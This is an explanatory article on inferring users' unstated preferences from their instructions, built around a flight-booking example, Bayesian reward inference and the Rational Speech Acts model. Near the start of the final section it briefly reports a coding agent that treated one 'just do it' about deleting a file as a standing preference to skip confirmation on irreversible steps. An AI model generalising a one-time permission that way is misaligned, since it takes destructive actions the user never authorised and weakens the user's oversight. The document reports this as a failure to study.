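# Inferring unstated preferences from instructions given in context

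## How an instruction can reveal more than the option it picks

People who use a software agent to book travel or order goods mostly tell it what to do next and seldom set out their preferences in full. An instruction still carries evidence about those preferences, because the user chose one option over others and one way of naming it over others. Inferring unstated preferences from instructions means using that evidence to estimate what the user cares about, so that the agent can act sensibly later, when it has no instruction to follow. This work draws on older research in machine learning on what choices reveal, and in philosophy and linguistics on what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

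Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a user who tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." Suppose that the agent has found three flights, all leaving at the same hour:

| Airline | Price (dollars) | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 400 | 0 |
| Delta | 250 | 1 |
| American | 200 | 1 |

Only one flight fits the request, so the agent knows what to book. It can also infer something about the user's preferences, because she passed over a fare at half the price. She may like JetBlue, she may dislike changing planes, or she may (less plausibly) like expensive flights. On this list, "the nonstop flight" or "the expensive flight" would have picked out the same flight, so her choice to name the airline is some reason to think that it mattered most to her. It is no reason to think that she enjoys paying more. As Lin and colleagues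 point out, JetBlue may have outweighed a preference for cheap flights, and the user may still want the cheaper of two flights when all else is equal. The agent can't tell from the flight or the phrase when she likes to travel, since the departure times do not differ, or what she would do if JetBlue charged 700 dollars.

The three flights are the *option set*, the alternatives actually available when the user gives the instruction. Airline, price and number of stops are *attributes*, properties on which options differ. *Preference weights* are numbers for how much a user values each attribute. Lin and colleagues assume that a user scores an option by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding up the results:

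$$R_w(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + w_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + w_K\phi_K(x)$$

$\phi_k(x)$ is the value of attribute $k$ for option $x$, and $R_w(x)$ is the option's reward. *Choice evidence* is what a listener can infer from the option the user asked for, given the options she rejected. *Wording evidence* is what a listener can infer from how she described that option, given the other ways she could have described it. *Carry-over* is using an inferred preference in a later decision with different options.

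Users can also talk about their preferences directly. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) distinguish *instructions*, which a speaker uses to tell the listener which option to take now, from *descriptions*, which she uses to tell him which attributes are good or bad. An expert foraging for mushrooms with a beginner can tell him to pick a particular one or explain how to recognize the toxic kinds. Many real utterances combine the two. One participant in the flight study by Lin and colleagues typed "one stop that is short", which selects a flight and also hints at a lasting preference. A speaker's choice between instruction and description depends partly on her horizon, the number of decisions she expects her words to guide.

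### What the choice shows

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behavior that scores highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In the flight example, the behavior is a single choice and the reward function is the user's set of weights.

People do not always take the option they would score highest, so researchers usually model them as noisily rational. In the Boltzmann model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to interpret many kinds of human feedback, the chance that a person with weights $w$ picks option $x$ from option set $C$ is

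$$P(x \mid w, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_w(x))}{\sum_{x' \in C} \exp(\beta R_w(x'))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. She picks at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always picks the best option when it is large. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by showing that it assumes as little as possible about a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best. To estimate the weights from a choice, the listener multiplies the probability of that choice under each possible set of weights by the probability it gave those weights beforehand, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

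Four invented users show how much one choice can and cannot settle. Suppose the agent thinks each of them equally likely at the start, sets $\beta$ to 1, and measures price in hundreds of dollars. The last column gives the agent's belief after the user has chosen the JetBlue flight, with rounded figures:

| User | Weight on JetBlue | Weight on nonstop | Weight on price | Chance of choosing JetBlue flight | Belief after the choice |
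|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue loyalist | 5 | 0 | −1 | 93% | 35% |
| Nonstop flyer | 0 | 5 | −1 | 93% | 35% |
| Big spender | 0 | 0 | +1 | 74% | 28% |
| Bargain hunter | 0 | 0 | −1 | 8% | 3% |

The choice all but rules out the bargain hunter. It doesn't help the agent distinguish the JetBlue loyalist from the nonstop flyer, because the only JetBlue flight is also the only nonstop one and the two users' scores match for every flight on the list. Repeating the same choice wouldn't help either. The big spender remains a possibility mainly because the agent began with equal odds for each user. An agent that knew how few people like high fares would have given the big spender much lower odds from the start.

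If the user never errs, her choice means the JetBlue flight must score at least as high as each of the others. Jeon and colleagues note that, when rewards are weighted sums, one such comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half. Here the comparison with American implies that JetBlue and the nonstop route are together worth at least 200 dollars to a user who dislikes paying, but it doesn't show how much of that value comes from the airline and how much from the route. The figure also depends on which flights she saw. If she had seen only the JetBlue and Delta flights, the agent could infer a minimum of only 150 dollars. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system that guesses a person's options wrongly may infer the wrong reward.

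In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the term degeneracy for this ambiguity, in which a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behavior optimal. They chose among these functions with a rule of thumb, preferring the one under which the observed behavior outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead preserved the uncertainty by keeping a probability distribution over reward functions, as in the table above.

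Whether the ambiguity does harm depends on what the agent will do next. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove results about what a learner could recover even from unlimited data. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the task at hand, the learner doesn't need to tell them apart. That condition holds for today's booking, since the user has named her flight. But suppose that next week the agent must choose alone between a JetBlue flight with one stop for 300 dollars and a nonstop Delta flight for 350. The JetBlue loyalist wants JetBlue, while the nonstop flyer and the big spender want Delta, so the agent can't decide from the earlier choice alone. Skalse and colleagues' framework also explains why combining different sources of data, or observing behavior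 across several tasks, can remove some of the ambiguity. The user's wording is one such additional source, which the agent already has from the instruction.

### What the wording adds

The classic account of how listeners go beyond literal words comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice argued that conversation is a cooperative activity and that listeners assume speakers contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. He set out four kinds of maxims for speakers: give enough information and no more (Quantity), do not say what you believe false or lack evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and brief (Manner). A listener who assumes that the speaker is following these maxims can work out what she must have had in mind. If a stranded driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner,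 the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it may be open, since the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. Grice called such an inference an implicature.

Grice stated the maxims for the exchange of information but held that the scheme should also cover talk meant to direct other people's actions, such as the instruction in the booking case. He also expected some implicatures to depend on which of two terms a speaker uses for the same thing, such as "Harold Wilson" or "the British Prime Minister" when Wilson held that office. "The JetBlue flight" and "the nonstop flight" are another such pair.

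Grice's account also gives an agent reasons for caution. A speaker can cancel an implicature, for instance by adding "but I don't mind which airline." And when several explanations fit a remark equally well, what the speaker implied is indeterminate. Our user may have named JetBlue because she likes the airline, or because an airline's name is the usual and shortest way to refer to a flight.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

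Grice's maxims do not specify how strongly a listener should believe an implicature. The Rational Speech Acts model, introduced by Frank and Goodman (2012) in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turns Grice's idea into a three-step calculation. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as the most prominent formal account in its field.

It begins with a literal listener, who knows only what words mean. On hearing utterance $u$, this listener rules out every state of the world $s$ in which $u$ is false:

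$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto \mathcal{L}(u,s)\,P(s)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(u,s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 if it is false, and $P(s)$ is how likely $s$ was beforehand. Next comes a speaker, who knows the true state and prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to it at little cost $c(u)$ in effort:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - c(u)]\big)$$

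This is the noisily rational choice rule again, with utterances in place of flights and $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. Finally, a *pragmatic listener* asks which state would have led such a speaker to say what she said:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Sumers and colleagues illustrate the model with a speaker, Alice, who says, "I ate some of the cookies." Her listener, Bob, takes her to mean some but not all. Suppose there were three cookies, Bob knows she ate at least one, and she could have said "some" or "all" equally easily. "Some" is literally true whether she ate one, two or three, so the literal listener gives each a probability of one third. "All" is literally true only if she ate three.

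If Alice had eaten all three, then with $\alpha$ at 1 she would say "all" three times out of four, because the literal listener is three times as likely to infer the right number from "all" as from "some". If she had eaten one or two, she could truthfully say only "some". When Bob hears "some", he therefore lowers the probability that she ate all three from one third to one ninth. With $\alpha$ at 4, which represents a more careful speaker, that probability falls below 1 percent.

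The inference depends on what the speaker knows. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes an experiment in which people heard that some of a set of letters had checks inside, and their judgments varied with whether the speaker had opened all the letters. A booking agent faces the same issue when it does not know which flights the user looked at. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) shows that the model's speaker formula rewards truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner.

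Frank and Goodman tested the model by showing people three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and asking them to bet on which one a speaker meant by "blue". In Scontras and colleagues' worked version, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with listeners' average bets and at 0.98 with the bets of people who chose the words.

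That match is weaker evidence of pragmatic reasoning than it looks. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that this kind of reasoning could single out an object in only about 17 percent of the original items. In three new experiments, a model of a literal listener that also accounted for which objects people expected a speaker to mention fitted the responses as well as the full model. Speakers chose informative words, but listeners rarely reasoned about that. Researchers therefore cannot conclude from a good fit that pragmatic reasoning contributes anything unless they also test a simpler model without it.

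If the booking agent is unsure only about which flight the user wants, "the JetBlue flight", "the nonstop flight" and "the expensive flight" are equally informative, and the basic model gives the user no reason to prefer one unless it takes less effort to say. Jeon and colleagues' treatment of language has the same limit, since it scores an utterance by the rewards of the behaviors that fit it, and all three phrases fit the same flight. The user's wording is evidence about her weights only if she also wants to convey something about them, as Lin and colleagues assume in their flight-booking model.

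Whether real users speak that way is an empirical question. An agent that considers only the choice cannot tell whether the user prefers JetBlue or nonstop flights, and one that considers only the words misses the 200-dollar fare the user turned down. The useful test is whether inferring preferences from the instruction and the options together gives higher held-out accuracy than using either alone, where held-out accuracy is how often the inferred preferences pick the user's best option from sets the agent has not seen.

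## Theory: inferring preferences from the wording and the options together

Lin and colleagues assume that a user who asks for a flight may want to teach the agent something for next time as well as get the right flight booked now. The agent can't tell which purpose shaped her words, so the model assigns each purpose a probability and infers her preferences from her words.

### From preferences to words and back

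For preference weights $w$, utterance $u$ and option set $C$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid u, C) \propto P_S(u \mid w, C)\,P(w)$$

where $P_S(u \mid w, C)$ is the probability that a speaker with those weights, looking at those options, would say $u$. To find it, suppose that the speaker first settles on an option $x$ and then looks for words. Adding up over the options she might have settled on gives

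$$P_S(u \mid w, C) = \sum_{x \in C} P(u \mid x, w, C)\,P(x \mid w, C)$$

The factor $P(x \mid w, C)$ is the noisily rational choice rule. Lin and colleagues set its parameter $\beta$ to infinity when they ran the model, because speakers in their data mostly referred to the best flight. A speaker in the model therefore always has her best option in mind.

The other factor contains the model's main assumption:

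$$P(u \mid x, w, C) = \alpha\,P_{\text{refer}}(u \mid x, C) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{desc}}(u \mid w)$$

With probability $\alpha$ the speaker is only trying to get $x$ booked, and her weights have no further influence on her words. With probability $1-\alpha$ she is describing her preferences, and her words depend on her weights alone. Lin and colleagues call $\alpha$ the speaker's "nearsightedness".

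Substituting this into the sum gives the full speaker model. $P_{\text{desc}}$ is the same for every $x$, and the probabilities of the options add up to one, so it comes out of the sum:

$$P_S(u \mid w, C) = \alpha \underbrace{\sum_{x \in C} P_{\text{refer}}(u \mid x, C)\,P(x \mid w, C)}_{\text{action term}} + (1-\alpha)\underbrace{P_{\text{desc}}(u \mid w)}_{\text{description term}}$$

$P_{\text{refer}}$ comes from a base listener $L$, an ordinary instruction follower that matches requests to flights:

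$$P_{\text{refer}}(u \mid x, C) = \frac{L(x \mid u, C)}{\sum_{u'} L(x \mid u', C)}$$

A speaker is likely to use a phrase if it would lead the base listener to the right flight more reliably than other phrases. Lin and colleagues trained neural networks for both the base listener and the description term, using requests people typed in a flight-booking game.

When the user makes another request, the agent treats its current belief as the new prior:

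$$P(w \mid u_{1:i}, C_{1:i}) \propto P_S(u_i \mid w, C_i)\,P(w \mid u_{1:i-1}, C_{1:i-1})$$

Lin and colleagues instead multiply the earlier belief by the posterior from the new round alone. This gives the same result when the prior is uniform, as theirs is, but it would count any other prior again in every round.

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 leaves only the action term. If the speaker always has her best option in mind, any two sets of weights that favor the same flight then give her words the same likelihood. Lin and colleagues identify this setting with earlier systems that translated an instruction into an action and then applied inverse reinforcement learning to the action. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves only the description term, which does not depend on the options. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" would then be the same evidence whether the other fares were 200 dollars or 2,000. In Lin and colleagues'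 experiments, the mixture had higher held-out accuracy than either extreme, though it beat the description term alone by little more than one percentage point.

### A worked example

If we ignore stops, the three flights in the opening example are JetBlue at $400, Delta at $250 and American at $200. Suppose the agent is considering two hypotheses, J and E, and thinks them equally likely. Under J, the user likes JetBlue and is indifferent to price. Under E, she likes expensive flights and is indifferent to the airline. The JetBlue flight is the best of the three under both hypotheses.

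Suppose also that she can say only "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". Each phrase identifies the flight perfectly, so $P_{\text{refer}}$ is 0.5 for each. If she is describing her preferences, she says "JetBlue" with probability 0.9 under J and 0.1 under E. She says "the JetBlue flight". With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the likelihoods are

$$P_S(\text{JetBlue} \mid J) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70$$

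$$P_S(\text{JetBlue} \mid E) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

The agent's belief in J rises from 0.50 to 0.70. An agent that considered only the choice would stay at 0.50, and one that considered only the description would rise to 0.90.

If the user makes the same request from the same list a week later, belief in J reaches 0.84, while the choice-only agent would still be at 0.50. A list is more informative when the hypotheses predict different choices from it. Suppose the second list instead has a JetBlue flight for 200 dollars and a Delta flight for 400, and she again asks for JetBlue. A user who liked expensive flights would have wanted Delta, so the likelihoods are 0.95 and 0.05, and belief in J rises from 0.70 to 0.98.

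### Words needed to identify the option

Now go back to the first request and add a Delta flight at 380 dollars to the list. The JetBlue flight is still the best under both hypotheses, but "the expensive flight" could now mean either of two flights. If the base listener divides its guess evenly between them, the referring probability of "JetBlue" becomes

$$P_{\text{refer}}(\text{JetBlue} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

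The likelihoods are now about 0.78 under J and 0.38 under E, so belief in J is 0.67 instead of 0.70. The user has asked for the same flight in the same words, but she partly needed the word "JetBlue" to identify the flight, so her wording is weaker evidence of a lasting preference.

Writing $q$ for the referring probability shows where the discount comes from:

$$\frac{P_S(\text{JetBlue} \mid J)}{P_S(\text{JetBlue} \mid E)} = \frac{\alpha q + (1-\alpha)\,0.9}{\alpha q + (1-\alpha)\,0.1}$$

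A larger $q$ adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator, which pulls the ratio toward 1. But even if "JetBlue" were the only phrase that identified the flight ($q = 1$), belief in J would fall only to 0.63. This is because $\alpha$ is fixed at 0.5, so the agent always assumes a 50% chance that the user was describing her preferences, even when she had no other way to ask for the flight.

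A habit of using the airline's name would weaken the evidence in the same way, but the formula for $P_{\text{refer}}$ does not separately account for how short or customary a phrase is. If travelers who only wanted to point to a flight used the airline's name 80 percent of the time, $q$ would be 0.8 and belief in J would be 0.65.

The result of 0.67 also depends on the added flight costing less than the JetBlue one:

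| Added Delta flight | Best flight under E | Likelihood under J | Likelihood under E | Belief in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | JetBlue | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 380 dollars | JetBlue | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 400 dollars | JetBlue and Delta tie | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 420 dollars | Delta | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

At 420 dollars, the user passed over a more expensive flight, and that choice is evidence against E. E keeps a little probability because, under the description term, a speaker need not be asking for her best flight. With $\beta$ at infinity, raising the Delta fare from 399 to 401 dollars would raise the probability of J from 0.67 to 0.94. A finite $\beta$ would smooth out that jump.

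### Booking without an instruction

Next week the agent must choose alone between a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive Delta flight. The standard rule is to weight each option's value under a hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses this rule to define an ideal assistant for choices among three flights:

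$$EU(x) = \sum_w P(w)\,R_w(x)$$

Suppose getting the attribute she likes is worth one unit to the user under either hypothesis. After the original request, JetBlue has an expected value of 0.70 and Delta 0.30, so the agent books JetBlue. For the choice-only agent, the two flights tie. Lin and colleagues average the weights first, then pick the flight that scores highest with those averages, which gives the same answer when rewards are weighted sums.

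The discount for identifying words can change the booking if the stakes are uneven. Suppose an expensive flight is worth 2.2 units to a user who likes expensive flights, while JetBlue is still worth one unit to a user who likes JetBlue. If the agent's belief in J is 0.70, JetBlue has the higher expected value, 0.70 to 0.66. If the belief is 0.67, Delta does, 0.72 to 0.67. The example leaves out a common kind of traveler, who likes both JetBlue and saving money. The cheap JetBlue flight would suit her on both counts, so an agent that included her among its hypotheses would have more reason to book it.

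In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) draw a stronger conclusion from this kind of comparison. They ask people which of two options they prefer and which attributes mattered, and assume that any attribute a person leaves out is irrelevant. They then create extra training data by swapping the values of the unmentioned attributes. If a user prefers JetBlue at $400 to Delta at $250 and mentions only the airline, they infer that she also prefers JetBlue at $250 to Delta at $400. This is the booking decision above, and their method rules out the possibility that she likes expensive flights.

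Peng and colleagues tried this on people's descriptions from the flight data of Lin and colleagues, using the language model GPT-4 to extract the attributes each person mentioned. Across 20 sets of preferences, their method learned accurate weights from fewer comparisons than a method that used the comparisons alone. But they had a better reason than a booking agent has to draw conclusions from what a user leaves out, because their method asks users what matters. A user who is just ordering a flight may leave out the price because nobody has asked about it. Peng and colleagues also point out that an attribute may be irrelevant in general or only for the values at hand. They make the second, more cautious assumption and exchange only values that appear in the pair.

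### Linear weights and a uniform prior

When a reward is a weighted sum, a preference for JetBlue adds the same amount to every JetBlue flight. But a user who likes JetBlue for its legroom may care about the airline on a six-hour flight and hardly at all on a short one, so a single airline weight would be wrong for one of the trips. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into attributes. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without any view about bounciness, color or size.

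The main test of the model could not reveal such failures because Lin and colleagues gave each participant a made-up set of linear preferences. They drew each of the eight weights at random from five values between −1 and 1, so every set of weights was equally likely and a uniform prior was correct.

For use outside the game, Lin and colleagues suggest a prior in which people tend to like cheaper flights. In the worked example, suppose only one user in twenty liked expensive flights and the rest liked JetBlue. Belief in J would start at 0.95, and the request for "the JetBlue flight" would raise it only to 0.98, so the belief would come far more from the prior than from the wording.

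*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way to get a prior from the user herself. Each time she chooses between two options, the system shows her what it would infer, and she confirms or edits it. Her answers determine the center of a bell-shaped prior over the weights, and the system then fits the weights to her choices. A traveler who saw "you prefer more expensive flights" could correct it immediately. This takes some effort that inference from ordinary requests is meant to spare her, but one correction could settle a question that repeated requests from the same list leave open.

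### One value of alpha for every request

Lin and colleagues use the example "i like the cheap jetblue flight" to show why their two kinds of evidence are hard to combine. The speaker may like JetBlue in general, or she may want a cheap flight that happens to be the JetBlue one. During training, the researchers used a hidden variable to sort utterances loosely into those that describe a flight and those that describe preferences, but in testing they set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for every utterance. An oracle that used whichever extreme value of $\alpha$ worked better in each round raised held-out accuracy from 59.1 to 62.9 percent. No real agent could do this, because the oracle has to know the user's true preferences, but the improvement shows that telling the two kinds of utterance apart could help.

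For a single request, uncertainty about $\alpha$ makes no difference, because the likelihood is linear in $\alpha$ and so depends only on its average value. Across several requests from the same person, it does matter. Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to a user always pointing to flights and always describing her preferences. After two requests for "the JetBlue flight" from the original list, its belief in J would be 0.80, compared with 0.84 when $\alpha$ is fixed at 0.5. The belief is lower because she may have been merely pointing both times.

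Models of other kinds of speech already estimate such a trade-off. Scontras and colleagues describe a model of politeness in which a speaker balances being informative against being kind, and the listener infers both the truth and how the speaker weighed the two goals. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) found, in experiments with a signaling game, that people cared about both what their listener would believe and what the listener would do. When these goals conflicted, people made graded trade-offs between them.

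That finding supports having two purposes in the model, but it fits less well with how Lin and colleagues combine them. In their model, each utterance serves one purpose or the other. Many real utterances serve both, and a speaker who balances two goals would especially favor phrases that are good for both. One way to model such a speaker is to multiply the square roots of each phrase's referring and description probabilities and then rescale. In the worked example, belief in J becomes 0.75 with the original list and 0.72 after the 380-dollar Delta flight is added. The discount for identifying words therefore doesn't depend on exactly how the two purposes are combined, although the size of the belief does.

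An experimenter who wants to estimate $\alpha$ also needs options with a range of values, because without them the speaker's two purposes lead to the same behavior. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) compared three simulated speakers. One aimed to give the listener true beliefs, one to get the best option chosen, and one to give beliefs that lead to good choices. All three behaved identically in an ordinary reference game, where exactly one object is right and the others are worth nothing.

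### Descriptions that depend on the options

The description term does not depend on the option set, but speakers choose their words with the options in mind. If every flight on the list is a JetBlue flight, a user who loves JetBlue has no reason to name the airline and might say "the early flight." The description term would still treat the omission as evidence against her liking JetBlue, just as strong as if Delta and American had been on the list.

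When Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues gave the options different values, their simulated speakers did adapt to the available options. The options were colored shapes, each color and shape had a value, and the speaker could send one message stating the value of one feature. The speaker optimized only for true beliefs chose at random among the true messages, including useless ones. The speaker optimized only for the listener's next choice talked about features that mattered for that choice, but exaggerated so much that only 33 percent of its messages were true. It might say that circles are worth 2 when they are worth 1, to make the listener more likely to pick a circle that happens to be the best option.

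In the choice at hand, the listener earned an average reward of 1.18 from the exaggerating speaker and 0.54 from the truthful one. Across all the sets of three options the listener might have faced, the listener earned less from the exaggerating speaker, 0.49 against 0.54. A traveler who says "I only fly JetBlue" to get a booking over with may be exaggerating in a similar way. An agent that interpreted her remark without considering the flights listed would carry the exaggeration into later bookings. The simulations used a listener who takes every message literally. They show what a speaker focused on the present choice would do, but not how often people speak that way.

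### A finite list of alternative phrases

Both parts of the speaker model compare the user's phrase with others she could have used, so the model needs a list of alternatives. Lin and colleagues used the distinct utterances in their training data that were shorter than eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and contained no digits. One of their participants typed "i like the flight that is $64", and such a list contains no close alternative to that phrase.

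The inferred preference depends on which phrases the modeler lists as things the user could have said. In the example with the 380-dollar Delta flight, "the expensive flight" was ambiguous. Adding "the most expensive flight" to the list gives the user a second precise way to ask, and lowers the referring probability of "JetBlue" from 0.67 to 0.40. If users who describe a liking for high prices are equally likely to use either price phrase, belief in J rises from 0.67 to 0.72, even though the user said the same thing in both cases.

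Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, say that modelers have usually written such lists by hand and that running extra experiments to collect alternatives is expensive. They use a language model to propose phrases instead. In one test, the model suggests descriptions of a target object and then judges whether each is true of the other objects. A fixed rule selects the descriptions that exclude the most other objects, and the model adds detail to them for up to five rounds, until one description fits only the target. They found that language models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at judging them by formal criteria than by intuition.

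Longer lists seem to help. In *On the Same Wavelength* (2025), Rational Speech Acts speaker models consistently did better with 32 alternatives than with 10. A booking agent has a further difficulty, because the phrases worth considering depend on the speaker's goal, which is what the agent is trying to infer. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) therefore uses language models to generate separate lists of alternatives, one for a speaker who knows her goal and one for a listener who doesn't know it.

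### Every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues call their general account of human feedback reward-rational implicit choice. To interpret a signal, which can be almost anything a person does, a system needs to know the set of things she could have done instead. It also needs a grounding function $\psi$, which maps each of them to the behavior it would bring about. The noisily rational choice rule then gives the probability of signal $c$ as

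$$P(c \mid w, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \psi(c)}[R_w(x)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \psi(c')}[R_w(x)]\big)}$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of possible signals. If someone switches off a robot, for example, she could have done nothing. Switching it off means that the robot stays where it is, while doing nothing means that it carries on. The robot can therefore infer that she prefers its stopping to whatever it was about to do.

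For language, the set of options contains the possible utterances, and each utterance maps to a uniform distribution over the behaviors that fit it. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues state that their treatment of language is equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts model.

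For the original three flights, their formula and the choice-only version of the model by Lin and colleagues both leave belief in J at 0.50, since both phrases lead to the same booking. The two approaches give different results once the 380-dollar Delta flight is on the list. Suppose that JetBlue is worth one unit under J, each hundred dollars of fare is worth one unit under E, and $\beta$ is 1. "The expensive flight" now has an even chance of getting the Delta flight booked, which is worth a full unit less to a JetBlue lover but only a fifth of a unit less to a lover of high fares. The JetBlue lover therefore has more reason to be precise, and belief in J rises to 0.54. It stays at 0.50 in the choice-only version of Lin and colleagues' model, because that speaker wants exactly the right flight booked and gives no weight to how bad a mistake would be.

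Neither calculation accounts for a speaker who also wants to inform the agent's future choices. The general framework could do so by mapping each phrase to all the bookings the agent would make after hearing it, but that requires an assumption about how far ahead the speaker is thinking.

The framework also lets the agent combine signals by multiplying their likelihoods, provided the signals are independent once the weights are known. If a user clicks on the JetBlue flight and then remarks that it is JetBlue, her click has already identified the flight. If her remark is purely descriptive, multiplying gives a belief in J of 0.90, compared with 0.70 when a single phrase could have been either identifying the flight or describing her preferences.

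Several later systems combine behavior and words along these lines, often with a language model estimating how likely the words are:

- In a simulated grid world, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, inferred a team's goal from its members' moves and instructions. The results correlated at 0.96 with human judgments, and adding instructions made the inference faster and more certain than moves alone.
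- Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that uses the same kind of inference to act on ambiguous instructions.
- *Where and What* (2026) applies the idea to recommendations, comparing how likely the user's words would be if she liked an item with how likely they would be if she disliked it.

These systems infer a present goal or a liking for a particular item, but an agent would need a fuller set of weights to judge a new list of flights. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) does learn reward functions, for a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If a user says "Stay away" while demonstrating a path, a language model compares her path with the shortest one to infer what she was avoiding. It then marks which measurements matter, and training discourages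 the reward function from depending on the rest. The method performed up to 15 percent better than earlier ones that combined language with demonstrations, and it used up to 4.7 times less data.

Multiplying likelihoods is no longer reliable when the user decides which kind of signal to send, because, as Jeon and colleagues point out, that decision is also informative. They call it a meta-choice. For example, switching off a robot means something different if the person could have corrected its path instead. In their simulations, a robot that took the unused option into account learned more if the simulated person had considered that option, but made substantially worse inferences if she had not.

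These inferences depend on knowing what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

Freedman and colleagues prove that such a mistake causes zero expected loss if the person would have made the same choice from either set and the robot is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. The worst cases in their simulations arose when the person's best option was missing from the set she considered and each set also contained options that the other lacked. In extreme cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences.

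Even a correct list of options can mislead if it contains near-duplicates. Suppose a user is indifferent between airlines and sees one JetBlue flight and one Delta flight. The noisily rational choice rule gives her a 50 percent chance of taking JetBlue. If Delta lists three almost identical departures, that chance drops to 25 percent, so a request for JetBlue looks like much stronger evidence of loyalty.

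Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested two rules for predicting people's choices by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle. With one path on each side, 47.5 percent went left. When a separate group saw two additional paths on the right, 41 percent still went left, while the standard rule predicted 23 percent. A modified rule that treats similar options as partly the same predicted 47.5 percent, which was statistically consistent with what people did.

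A booking agent can record the flights it displayed and group those that are nearly alike, but it has to guess which other phrases the user considered and rejected. What it infers from the user's wording therefore depends on that guess.

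## Theory: how far an inference from one instruction should reach

A user who tells an agent to "take the red one" may like red things in general or may only want the red one this time. An agent that mistakes a one-time choice for a general preference will apply the instruction in situations the user didn't mean it to cover. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a coding agent asked before deleting one file, and the user told it to "just do it." The agent then saved a note that the user prefers action over confirmation, even for irreversible steps. *RLVF* (2024) describes a similar error in language models that learn from verbal feedback and then apply it to prompts where it isn't relevant.

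Lin and colleagues allow for this ambiguity with a fixed probability that the speaker is only pointing. Sumers and colleagues instead model the speaker's horizon $H$, the number of decisions she expects her words to guide.

### The speaker's horizon

The speaker in the model is a foraging guide who can say one thing to a tourist. The tourist picks one mushroom from a patch the guide can see, then one from each of $H-1$ later patches the guide can't see. Mushrooms come in three colors and three textures. Green adds 2 points to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Red coloring and solid texture add nothing. Each patch holds three of the nine kinds, so there are 84 possible patches.

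If $\pi(x \mid u, C)$ is the chance that the tourist picks mushroom $x$ from patch $C$ after hearing $u$, the present reward of an utterance is

$$U_{\text{present}}(u \mid C, w) = \sum_{x \in C} \pi(x \mid u, C)\,R_w(x)$$

Its expected future reward is the average of the same quantity over the patches the tourist might meet later:

$$U_{\text{future}}(u \mid w) = \sum_{C'} P(C')\,U_{\text{present}}(u \mid C', w)$$

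The guide weighs the two by how many decisions each covers:

$$U(u \mid w, C, H) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)U_{\text{future}}$$

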